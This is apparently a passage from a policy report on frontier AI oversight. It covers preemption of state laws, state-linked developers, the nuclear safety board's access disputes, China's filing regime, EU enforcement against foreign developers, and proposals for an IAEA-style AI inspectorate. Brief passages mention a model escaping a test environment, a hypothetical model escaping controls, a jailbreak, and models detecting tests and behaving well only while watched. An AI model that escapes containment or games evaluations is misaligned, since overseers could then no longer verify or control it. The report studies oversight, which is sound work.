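The case for one national rulebook is strongest when states impose conflicting requirements on how a model must behave, since a developer may be unable to meet them all. The case is weaker for disclosure, because a developer can send the same report to several offices. The three state laws use the same computing threshold and $500 million revenue test. Their different deadlines and forms add some cost, but a company that large can afford it. Congress could reduce the cost by requiring states to accept a federal report wherever it covers the same facts.

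According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three main federal proposals would now override stronger state laws. Courts would still have to decide what "stronger" means. For example, California might have a broader definition of an incident than the federal law but a weaker audit requirement. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might override California's broader incident definition along with its weaker audit requirement, so Congress should tell them to compare the laws one duty at a time.

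Most of the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments, would start more than a year after enactment. If a federal law displaced state duties as soon as it was enacted, developers could have fewer obligations than before for a year or more. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

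## Developers owned by, funded by or working for the state

Disclosure rules are hardest to enforce against a developer that the regulator's own government owns or relies on. Bad safety news about the developer would also embarrass ministers, and some of its records may be military secrets.

A government may own an AI developer, fund it, direct its work or depend on it for defense and intelligence. These ties often overlap. For example, France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, and the French armed forces ministry has an agreement to use Mistral's models.

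### How each tie weakens disclosure

State ownership makes fines less useful. If a government owns 60% of a developer and fines it $1 billion, the treasury gains $1 billion, but the government's shares lose about $600 million in value. If the government owns the whole company, the fine only moves money from one public account to another. Managers may still dislike losing part of their budget, but they can ask a minister to restore it.

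In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities in the United States, such as power plants and water utilities. The public facilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them when they did.

Sometimes the regulator has no power to fine a public body. Ohio sued the US Energy Department over pollution at Fernald, a plant that processed uranium for nuclear weapons. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations of two pollution laws. Later that year, Congress amended one of them, the hazardous waste law, to allow such fines. California would probably face the same obstacle if a federal agency trained a frontier model and broke SB 53.

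Funding ties a developer to the state less closely than ownership does, but a ministry that has invested public money in a developer will not welcome a report that the developer's models are unsafe. Public funding can also improve disclosure, because a government can make safety reports a condition of a grant without passing a law.

Officials who direct a developer's work are partly responsible for what goes wrong. If a minister pressed a developer to release a model early and the model then caused harm, an honest incident report would have to describe the minister's decision.

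A government may be reluctant to act against even a private company if it depends on that company or its customers. In 2004, Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating allegations that the arms company BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials. It dropped the Saudi inquiry in December 2006 after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and Britain's highest court later ruled that dropping it was lawful. American prosecutors also pursued BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to conspiring to mislead the US government and paid $400 million. An AI regulator could face similar pressure if it wanted to withdraw a model that an intelligence agency used every day.

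Secrecy law can make all of these problems worse. An engineer who works on a classified project can go to prison for describing it to someone without a security clearance. The people without clearance could include a state official, an outside assessor or the developer's own safety team.

A regulator also needs to know when a developer has ties to a state. The July text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Trahan's website would require large privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them when they register. Large publicly traded developers would have to name only owners of at least 50%, so they could leave out a government fund with a 20% stake. US securities rules already make most investors report stakes above 5% in listed companies, but the bill could use the 5% threshold for both kinds of developer.

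### What the military exemptions cover

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow. If a developer sells a model to both businesses and an army, the Act still covers the commercial model, and the European Commission can ask how the developer tested it.

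If a developer removes some of a model's safeguards for a defense ministry and the resulting system escapes its controls, the developer could argue that the incident was purely military and that it had nothing to report. But if the flaw was in the weights, which the military and commercial versions share, ordinary customers could face the same danger. The Commission would have good grounds to ask about the commercial model, but it might never learn of the incident.

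In the US, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government," as SB 53's does. Most of the bill's duties depend on that definition, including those on safety frameworks, quarterly summaries and outside assessments. For example, if the military lawfully used a model for cyberattacks, the developer would not have to assess the risk of an attack spreading and causing $1 billion in damage.

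Developers would have to report some incidents despite the exemption. The July text lists loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights as critical safety incidents without mentioning catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have to report losing control of a model during a military exercise, provided its staff knew about the incident and could lawfully describe it.

Under a separate rule in the bill, a developer that supplied a model in confidence for security reasons could delay publishing its release report until it supplied the model without that condition. It would still have to send the report to the under secretary of commerce by the start of the confidential deployment. This is a reasonable compromise, because the regulator would get the information on time. But if the model never went on general sale, the public would never see the report. The developer wouldn't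 have to send the deferred report to state attorneys general either, so the only person outside the developer guaranteed to receive it would be an official in the same administration as the customer.

An independent verification organization (IVO) could provide a second opinion only if its staff could see the classified work. The bill's verification section entitles them to unredacted access but does not mention security clearances. The under secretary could address this by requiring every IVO to employ a few assessors with clearances.

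### A safety board for nuclear weapons sites

The United States has tried independent oversight of dangerous, secret government work before. The Energy Department owns the sites that make and maintain US nuclear weapons, hires contractors to run them and regulates their nuclear safety itself. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check the department's work. The board oversees about 100 facilities at 10 sites, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It is meant to have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

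The board can investigate, station inspectors at the sites, set reporting deadlines that legally bind the secretary of energy, and make recommendations that the secretary must answer publicly, but it cannot fine anyone or close a building.

The board publishes each recommendation and, under the U.S. Code, gives the public 30 days to comment. According to *About Board Recommendations*, an archived guide to the process, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The secretary must publish the final decision with reasons and send it to committees in both houses of Congress. The department then has 90 days to produce a plan for anything the secretary accepts.

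For example, in February 2019 the board recommended changes to safety procedures at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The department accepted the recommendation but wrote a plan that the board considered inadequate. The board repeated its recommendation and held a public meeting that December, where the department agreed to write a new plan. By September 2020, the board was satisfied, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

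The secretary can also reject the board's recommendations. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River tritium plant in South Carolina, where an earthquake could start a fire and expose workers to radioactive tritium. The board could not force the department to make safety improvements at the plant, but it responded by requiring an annual report on them.

### The 2018 order and the response from Congress

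The board's advice depends on the information it can access. For two decades, the department followed a manual, first written with the board's help, that told staff to cooperate fully with the board. In May 2018, the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, only 18 days after the board had received a draft.

The order let the department refuse to share drafts and internal discussions. It also excluded lower-hazard facilities from oversight and defined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundaries, which left out workers on site. Contractors needed permission to deal with the board's staff, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*. That May, officials told the board that its staff could no longer attend certain safety deliberations that they had observed at Pantex since the 1990s.

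The department said it wanted to clarify who was responsible for what. The directors of its laboratories had complained in 2017 that the board had become a "de facto regulator," even for work unrelated to weapons. Their concern was fair, since Congress had created the board to give advice, and a contractor that takes instructions from two bodies may not know which to obey. But GAO found that several of the restrictions had no basis in the law.

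The board had subpoena power, but its chairman, Bruce Hamilton, was reluctant to rely on it. He told lawmakers he worried about having to use tougher tools "that slow down the process," according to *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 15*.

Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It replaced the board's right of "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" and confirmed that the board's work covered employees, internal deliberations and facilities at every hazard level. The secretary could deny information only to a person who lacked the right clearance or did not need it for their job. Both the board and the department had to report denials to Congress every six months. The department issued a new order in June 2020, and the two signed an agreement on sharing information in 2022.

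Public disagreement made this correction possible. The board held hearings on the order, senior officials had to defend it, and Congress could compare the two accounts. Changing the law still took 19 months.

### What happened in 2026

The new rights held for a few years. In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no denials for the previous six months.

The board's January 6, 2026 letter to Congress also reported no formal denials, but it described long delays. The board's staff had spent five months trying to discuss the fire safety of an underground laboratory in Nevada. Meanwhile, officials conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements for the laboratory, although the department's own expert-led analysis had found no technical justification for one.

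By July, the board was describing its access problems as the most significant in its history. Its letter of July 10, 2026 lists eight explicit denials in six months, compared here with the earlier rules:

| Subject | 2018 order | December 2019 law | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides what the board needs | The department, in effect | The board | Officials withheld a schedule of nuclear experiments as going beyond the board's mission |
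| Drafts and internal discussions | Department may refuse | Board has access | Officials refused reports and meetings as "pre-decisional" or internal |
| Information about other facilities | Department may exclude lower-hazard sites | Hazard level does not matter | Officials redacted material they classed as unrelated to defense nuclear facilities |

The board could not finish some reviews. One concerned the electrical testers that workers at Pantex use on nuclear explosives. A tester could be dangerous if it sent stray current into a weapon. The department stopped supporting that review in March while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction. The secretary also missed the board's legally binding May 30 deadline to explain how the department would resolve the access problems.

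The department may have had some legitimate reasons. Its staff may speak more freely without outsiders present, and some of the meetings covered facilities outside the board's remit. But the 2019 law had settled the question of internal deliberations, and the department can still decide what matters for safety by redacting a report.

The board could also no longer issue recommendations, its most reliable way of getting a public answer. It had fallen to two members in January 2025, and GAO warned that it would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings if it fell to one. By the summer of 2026, only Patricia Lee remained. The president and the Senate could therefore end the secretary's duty to answer new recommendations by leaving seats empty, without repealing any law.

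The public can also see less now. The board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

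A duty to answer publicly is worth copying for AI, because it makes a minister give reasons that experts and legislators can challenge. But the law also needs to deal with ministers who don't answer. It could treat any request unanswered after 30 days as a refusal and send it to Congress automatically. It could also let members of the oversight body stay until their successors arrive, and let a single remaining member issue recommendations.

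### The US government and its AI suppliers

The US government does not own any frontier developers, but it increasingly depends on them. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after it signed a similar one with OpenAI. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $200 million is only 0.4% of a year's sales, so the government may need these companies' models more than the companies need its money.

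The US government has other ways to put pressure on developers. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Lau and colleagues say that many people read the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency reportedly kept access to the company's Mythos model under a limited waiver.

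The same month, the administration imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two weeks. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The Commerce Department eventually accepted less, after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reconsider.

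The episode shows that a government can act firmly against a company whose models its own agencies use, but it is less reassuring about disclosure. Four House members from both parties had to write to Lutnick to ask about the action's legal basis. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements were secret "even to the administration itself." A company facing secret requirements has a reason to tell officials whatever will please them, and outsiders cannot check whether safety or politics decided the outcome.

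A dispute over codebreaking raises the opposite problem, that officials may want a developer to disclose less. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their joint statement on December 5 did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

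There is a strong case for keeping such findings secret for a while, since publishing a way to break a code before anyone has replaced it would help criminals. But the NSA breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so, unlike a safety regulator, it may sometimes want a weakness to stay unfixed.

SB 53 would not guarantee that a regulator heard about a discovery such as a model's ability to break codes. That ability affects the risk of a large cyberattack, so a developer might have to discuss it when releasing the model. However, the developer could redact the details on national security grounds and would not have to send California the full version. A federal regulator with cleared staff could read the findings without publishing them.

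The American AI Security Act would make the NSA the only reviewer of new models. The NSA has the expertise and the clearances, but it would be an awkward choice because it would be judging products that it uses and whose discoveries it may want for itself. Congress could require it to share its findings with a second cleared body that does not use the models, such as an inspector general.

### China's filing system

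China requires a government review before a chatbot reaches the public, which no American law does. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most general-purpose chatbots.

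The provider tests its own model or hires someone else to do so. It sends the results to the cyberspace administration's provincial office, which reviews the application before the national office does. Officials also test the models by asking them questions, the Financial Times reported in 2024. If a company builds an app on a model that has already completed the process, it can usually follow a simpler local procedure.

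Technical requirements published in February 2024 set out what the assessment covers. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

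Few of the 31 risks resemble those in Western frontier AI laws. The list starts with political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, then covers discrimination, business secrets, personal rights and unreliable answers. Under the 2024 requirements, providers should also pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but the requirements set no test or pass mark for these dangers.

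By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China lists each service's name, company and location, but not its test results, so outsiders can't tell how close an accepted model came to failing.

Under China's generative AI measures, a provider under inspection must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how people labeled it and how the algorithm works. Regulators in California have no comparable right. However, the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing, and the same exemption could keep military work outside the system.

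Chinese institutions discuss the more severe risks. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among catastrophic risks, and calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report was produced for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, and its contributors came from China's three state-owned telecom operators as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report leaves out military AI and does not represent any government's position, so it is better evidence of Chinese experts' concerns than of regulators' demands.

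State support and state control overlap in China but are distinct. State-owned China Telecom trains its own large models. Zhipu, a leading private developer, has taken money from government funds in several cities, including Beijing, whose internet office is the first to review its filings. DeepSeek, by contrast, started with money from its founder's hedge fund. China's cyberspace administration, which approves ByteDance's chatbots, has an indirect stake in the company. In 2021, an investor partly owned by a fund that the administration helped set up bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

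These ties do not always make Chinese regulators lenient. In 2022, the cyberspace administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, a year after ordering its app out of Chinese app stores. The regulator could probably be as severe with an AI developer. But it answers to a leadership that wants China to lead in AI, and it publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether it would delay an important model because of a risk that people could lose control of it.

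## Foreign developers and international inspection

China's internet regulator doesn't publish its test results, so a European official who wants to know how DeepSeek tested a model has to ask DeepSeek. The company keeps its staff and records in China, where the European Commission can't search an office or seize money to pay a fine.

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes the lawyer Elisabetta Righini as saying that a US address doesn't put a developer beyond the regulator's reach. Righini is right about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices and paying customers in Europe. A developer that releases its weights for free from another continent may have neither, and so may be beyond the regulator's reach in practice.

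European privacy regulators have already had trouble enforcing their rules against a foreign AI company. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, a total of about €95 million for collecting photos of people without permission. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. The Dutch regulator then began investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

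Officials have many more options when a foreign company has a local office. In December 2025, the European Commission carried out a surprise inspection in Ireland of the Chinese-owned shopping site Temu, in a case about foreign subsidies. According to Sorainen (2026), the Commission now suspects Temu of failing to hand over requested information and documents. If so, the inspection fell short, but the Commission can still pursue a company in Ireland.

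### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the AI Act is meant to give officials a local contact for foreign developers. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and supplies it to the AI Office on request. A representative who believes the developer is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the authorities (Friedl, 2025).

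If the representative resigned, the AI Office would get a useful warning but would have nobody left in the EU to question. Until then, the representative can hand over only what the developer has supplied. The Digital Services Act lets authorities hold a platform's representative liable for the platform's violations, but Article 54 of the AI Act has no such rule.

The duty also has a large exception for open-source models. Their developers need a representative only if the model counts as one of the most advanced, which normally means that training used more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes that models above that threshold must meet the safety rules whether they are open source or not. But DeepSeek-V3 probably used only about a third of that amount. The Commission told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown frontier capabilities were possible with less computing power.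 The developer of a capable open-source model below the threshold may therefore have no representative unless the Commission designates the model individually.

### What DeepSeek has done so far

DeepSeek's best-documented dealings with European regulators concern privacy. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked the service within days, and the ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

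That May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China comply with EU law or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither. TechSpot's *Germany asks Apple and Google to ban DeepSeek over illegal data transfers* reports that Kamp then asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. This kind of pressure can work without DeepSeek's cooperation, but only if Apple and Google agree with the regulator.

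South Korea got further with DeepSeek, which appointed a Korean representative in February 2025, days before the country's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended. The company then changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes the company's response in Europe as more reluctant, but says it eventually took meaningful steps there too. The article suggests that a small company facing many regulators at once may have dealt with some before others. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but also with defiance.

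Less is public about AI safety. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about 10 companies and questions about copyright to about 20, and that some of the recipients were Chinese, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) adds that the requests to several Chinese companies were binding. The Commission hasn't named those companies, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek received or answered a request.

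Chinese developers have also stayed out of the EU's voluntary codes. None was among the first companies to sign the Code of Practice in August 2025. A year later, the main Chinese model developers were also not among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate code on labeling AI content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Huxiu argues that these companies are caught between the EU and China, because expanding in Europe could conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad.

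### Why a recall fails for downloadable weights

If the Commission found that a DeepSeek model was dangerous and ordered a recall, DeepSeek could delete the weights from its own page, and officials could press Hugging Face and other hosts to do the same. But everyone who had already downloaded the weights could still use and copy them, and could train away the model's safeguards. By contrast, when Anthropic removed public access to Fable 5 in June, customers lost access at once because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

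In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Downloadable models suit hackers, who can run them privately and change their settings.

A regulator therefore has to act before the weights are published, and the developer's own government is best placed to do that. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. These decisions probably did more to protect European networks than an EU recall could have afterward.

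Regulators can test a model more easily when its weights are downloadable. The EU's Joint Research Centre and its cybersecurity agency are testing Chinese models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The research center runs them on its own computers and didn't need to ask the developers for special access. By contrast, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model by May 2026 without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. In June, Anthropic agreed to share it.

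European officials could examine the weights of China's models more easily than those of America's. But the weights don't show what the developer saw during training, whether an earlier version escaped from a test, or what the next model can do.

### Pressure on customers and computing suppliers

Officials can also put pressure on European businesses that use a foreign model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. A developer therefore can't use a license term to keep its model outside the law while European companies sell it. The rule doesn't cover people who use the weights privately.

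Strict enforcement would also be expensive for European companies. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen models into its software and that switching to DeepSeek cut the Estonian company Floxy's costs by about 92%. The brief disappearance of Fable 5 also made some European companies wary of relying on American suppliers.

Computing suppliers may offer better leverage. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents much of its computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. It has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

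The EU could make European data centers refuse large training jobs from developers that haven't answered the AI Office's questions. The AI Act doesn't require this. Such a rule would give the EU real influence over Moonshot, but little over a developer with enough chips in China, and it might push more developers to use Chinese chips.

### How nuclear inspection works

All these methods depend on the developer wanting something from the regulator's territory. An international inspectorate would instead depend on the developer's own government agreeing to let inspectors in. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

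Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The system has five stages:

- The country declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, then reports every change in its stocks.
- Inspectors visit the declared sites to weigh and sample material, check seals and review footage from the agency's cameras.
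- If the country has also accepted the Additional Protocol, it must declare related work such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal secret work. The agency created the protocol in 1997, after it had missed a secret weapons program in Iraq.
- If the agency still can't account for what it has found, it can request a special inspection at other locations.
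- If the country doesn't comply, the agency's 35-member board can refer it to the UN Security Council.

The routine work is a form of bookkeeping. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and has 88 kg left, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may be a measurement error, so inspectors compare it with the uncertainty of their instruments. They worry most about losses approaching 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amounts a country might need to make one bomb.

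### North Korea and Iran

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of them.

North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration in 1992, but nobody had been willing or able to force the sites open.

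Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after the United States had abandoned a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear work. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States later joined the attack. Libnanews' *Iran* reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

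Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has not been able to check that stock since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China can each veto a response there.

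The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the latest war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). Western governments called this sort of response "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

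The lack of access in Iran shows a risk that an AI inspectorate would also face, though it doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything. A government that expects an attack has good reason not to provide a complete list of its most important facilities, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear treaty by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The accused country may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but has no right to refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop it.

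The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of breaking the treaty, but no member is known to have requested one. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could face a challenge in return. An AI treaty that depended on governments accusing each other would probably have the same problem, so its inspectors would need the power to start an inquiry themselves.

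The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories without catching cheats. AI developers could make much the same argument.

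### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

On September 21, 2026, Norway and Finland launched an appeal for an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." Twenty other countries signed it, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey. The appeal also calls for compulsory testing before release, independent audits and joint reporting of serious incidents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

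The appeal creates nothing by itself, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The next day, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Carney discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, on November 17, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that Canada's account of the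 meeting gave no mechanism or timetable. On December 3, Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be created (Karadeglija, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, 2026).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan. It proposes an agency that would set safeguards for national AI regulators and check that countries followed them. Countries that didn't comply could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would therefore have a penalty that doesn't need a new Security Council vote, which the IAEA lacked with North Korea. But the penalty would work only while a few friendly countries controlled the chip supply, and China is trying hard to make its own advanced chips.

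### What an AI inspector would count

Belfield argues that frontier AI is suited to inspection because training needs huge, visible data centers. The supply chain is also concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59. An agency could give each chip an identity number, record its owner and check a random sample.

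| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to count it | Weigh and sample it | Check serial numbers | No reliable way once copies spread |
| Can the owner copy it? | No | No | Yes, easily |
| Amount that matters | Fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve | One copy |
| Switching to a dangerous use | Needs further enrichment | Needs only new software | Needs only new instructions or training |

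Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, enough to reach the American threshold. If its owner said that 90% of this had gone to serving customers, and inspectors could check that figure only to within ten percentage points, the margin of error could hide a training run at the EU threshold.

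Belfield describes one way to narrow the gap, in which auditors would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared job. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing the work. Belfield concedes that the whole approach would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centers. DeepSeek's results suggest this is a serious weakness.

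### Checking tests without taking secrets

Inspectors could test a model inside the developer's building, on computers with no outside connection, and leave without a copy. The developer would first give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the deployed model was the one they had tested.

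The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when they designed equipment to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. The equipment showed only a pass or fail light and hid the measurements, because they could have revealed how the weapon worked. The prototypes were successful, but the countries never used them for real inspections.

International inspection of AI would be harder. A fingerprint shows which model the inspectors tested, but not whether the developer has a better one elsewhere. A model might also detect the test and behave well during it. To discover this, inspectors may need to examine the model's internal workings, which developers guard closely. Tests for weapons knowledge are also secret, so the inspectors' own governments might not want to use their best questions on a rival's premises.

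### Why governments might agree

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argues that guardrails are in the interests of both China and the United States, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He would like an agency within the UN but is open to other arrangements. His argument has some basis, since American agents have broken into other companies' systems, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither country can therefore treat loss of control as only the other's problem. In their report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments.

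Supporters can also point out that imperfect inspection is better than none. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb partly explain this, but inspection also helped countries trust that their neighbors weren't building one.

Sceptics point out that the nuclear treaty imposes full inspections only on countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers decide which of their own sites to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first because they have most of the frontier developers, but these two countries also have the most secrets to lose and are best able to refuse.

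Others worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected when Anthropic's chief executive asked for looser antitrust rules so companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley companies shouldn't set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them," according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). An agency that borrowed its experts from those companies could have the same effect.

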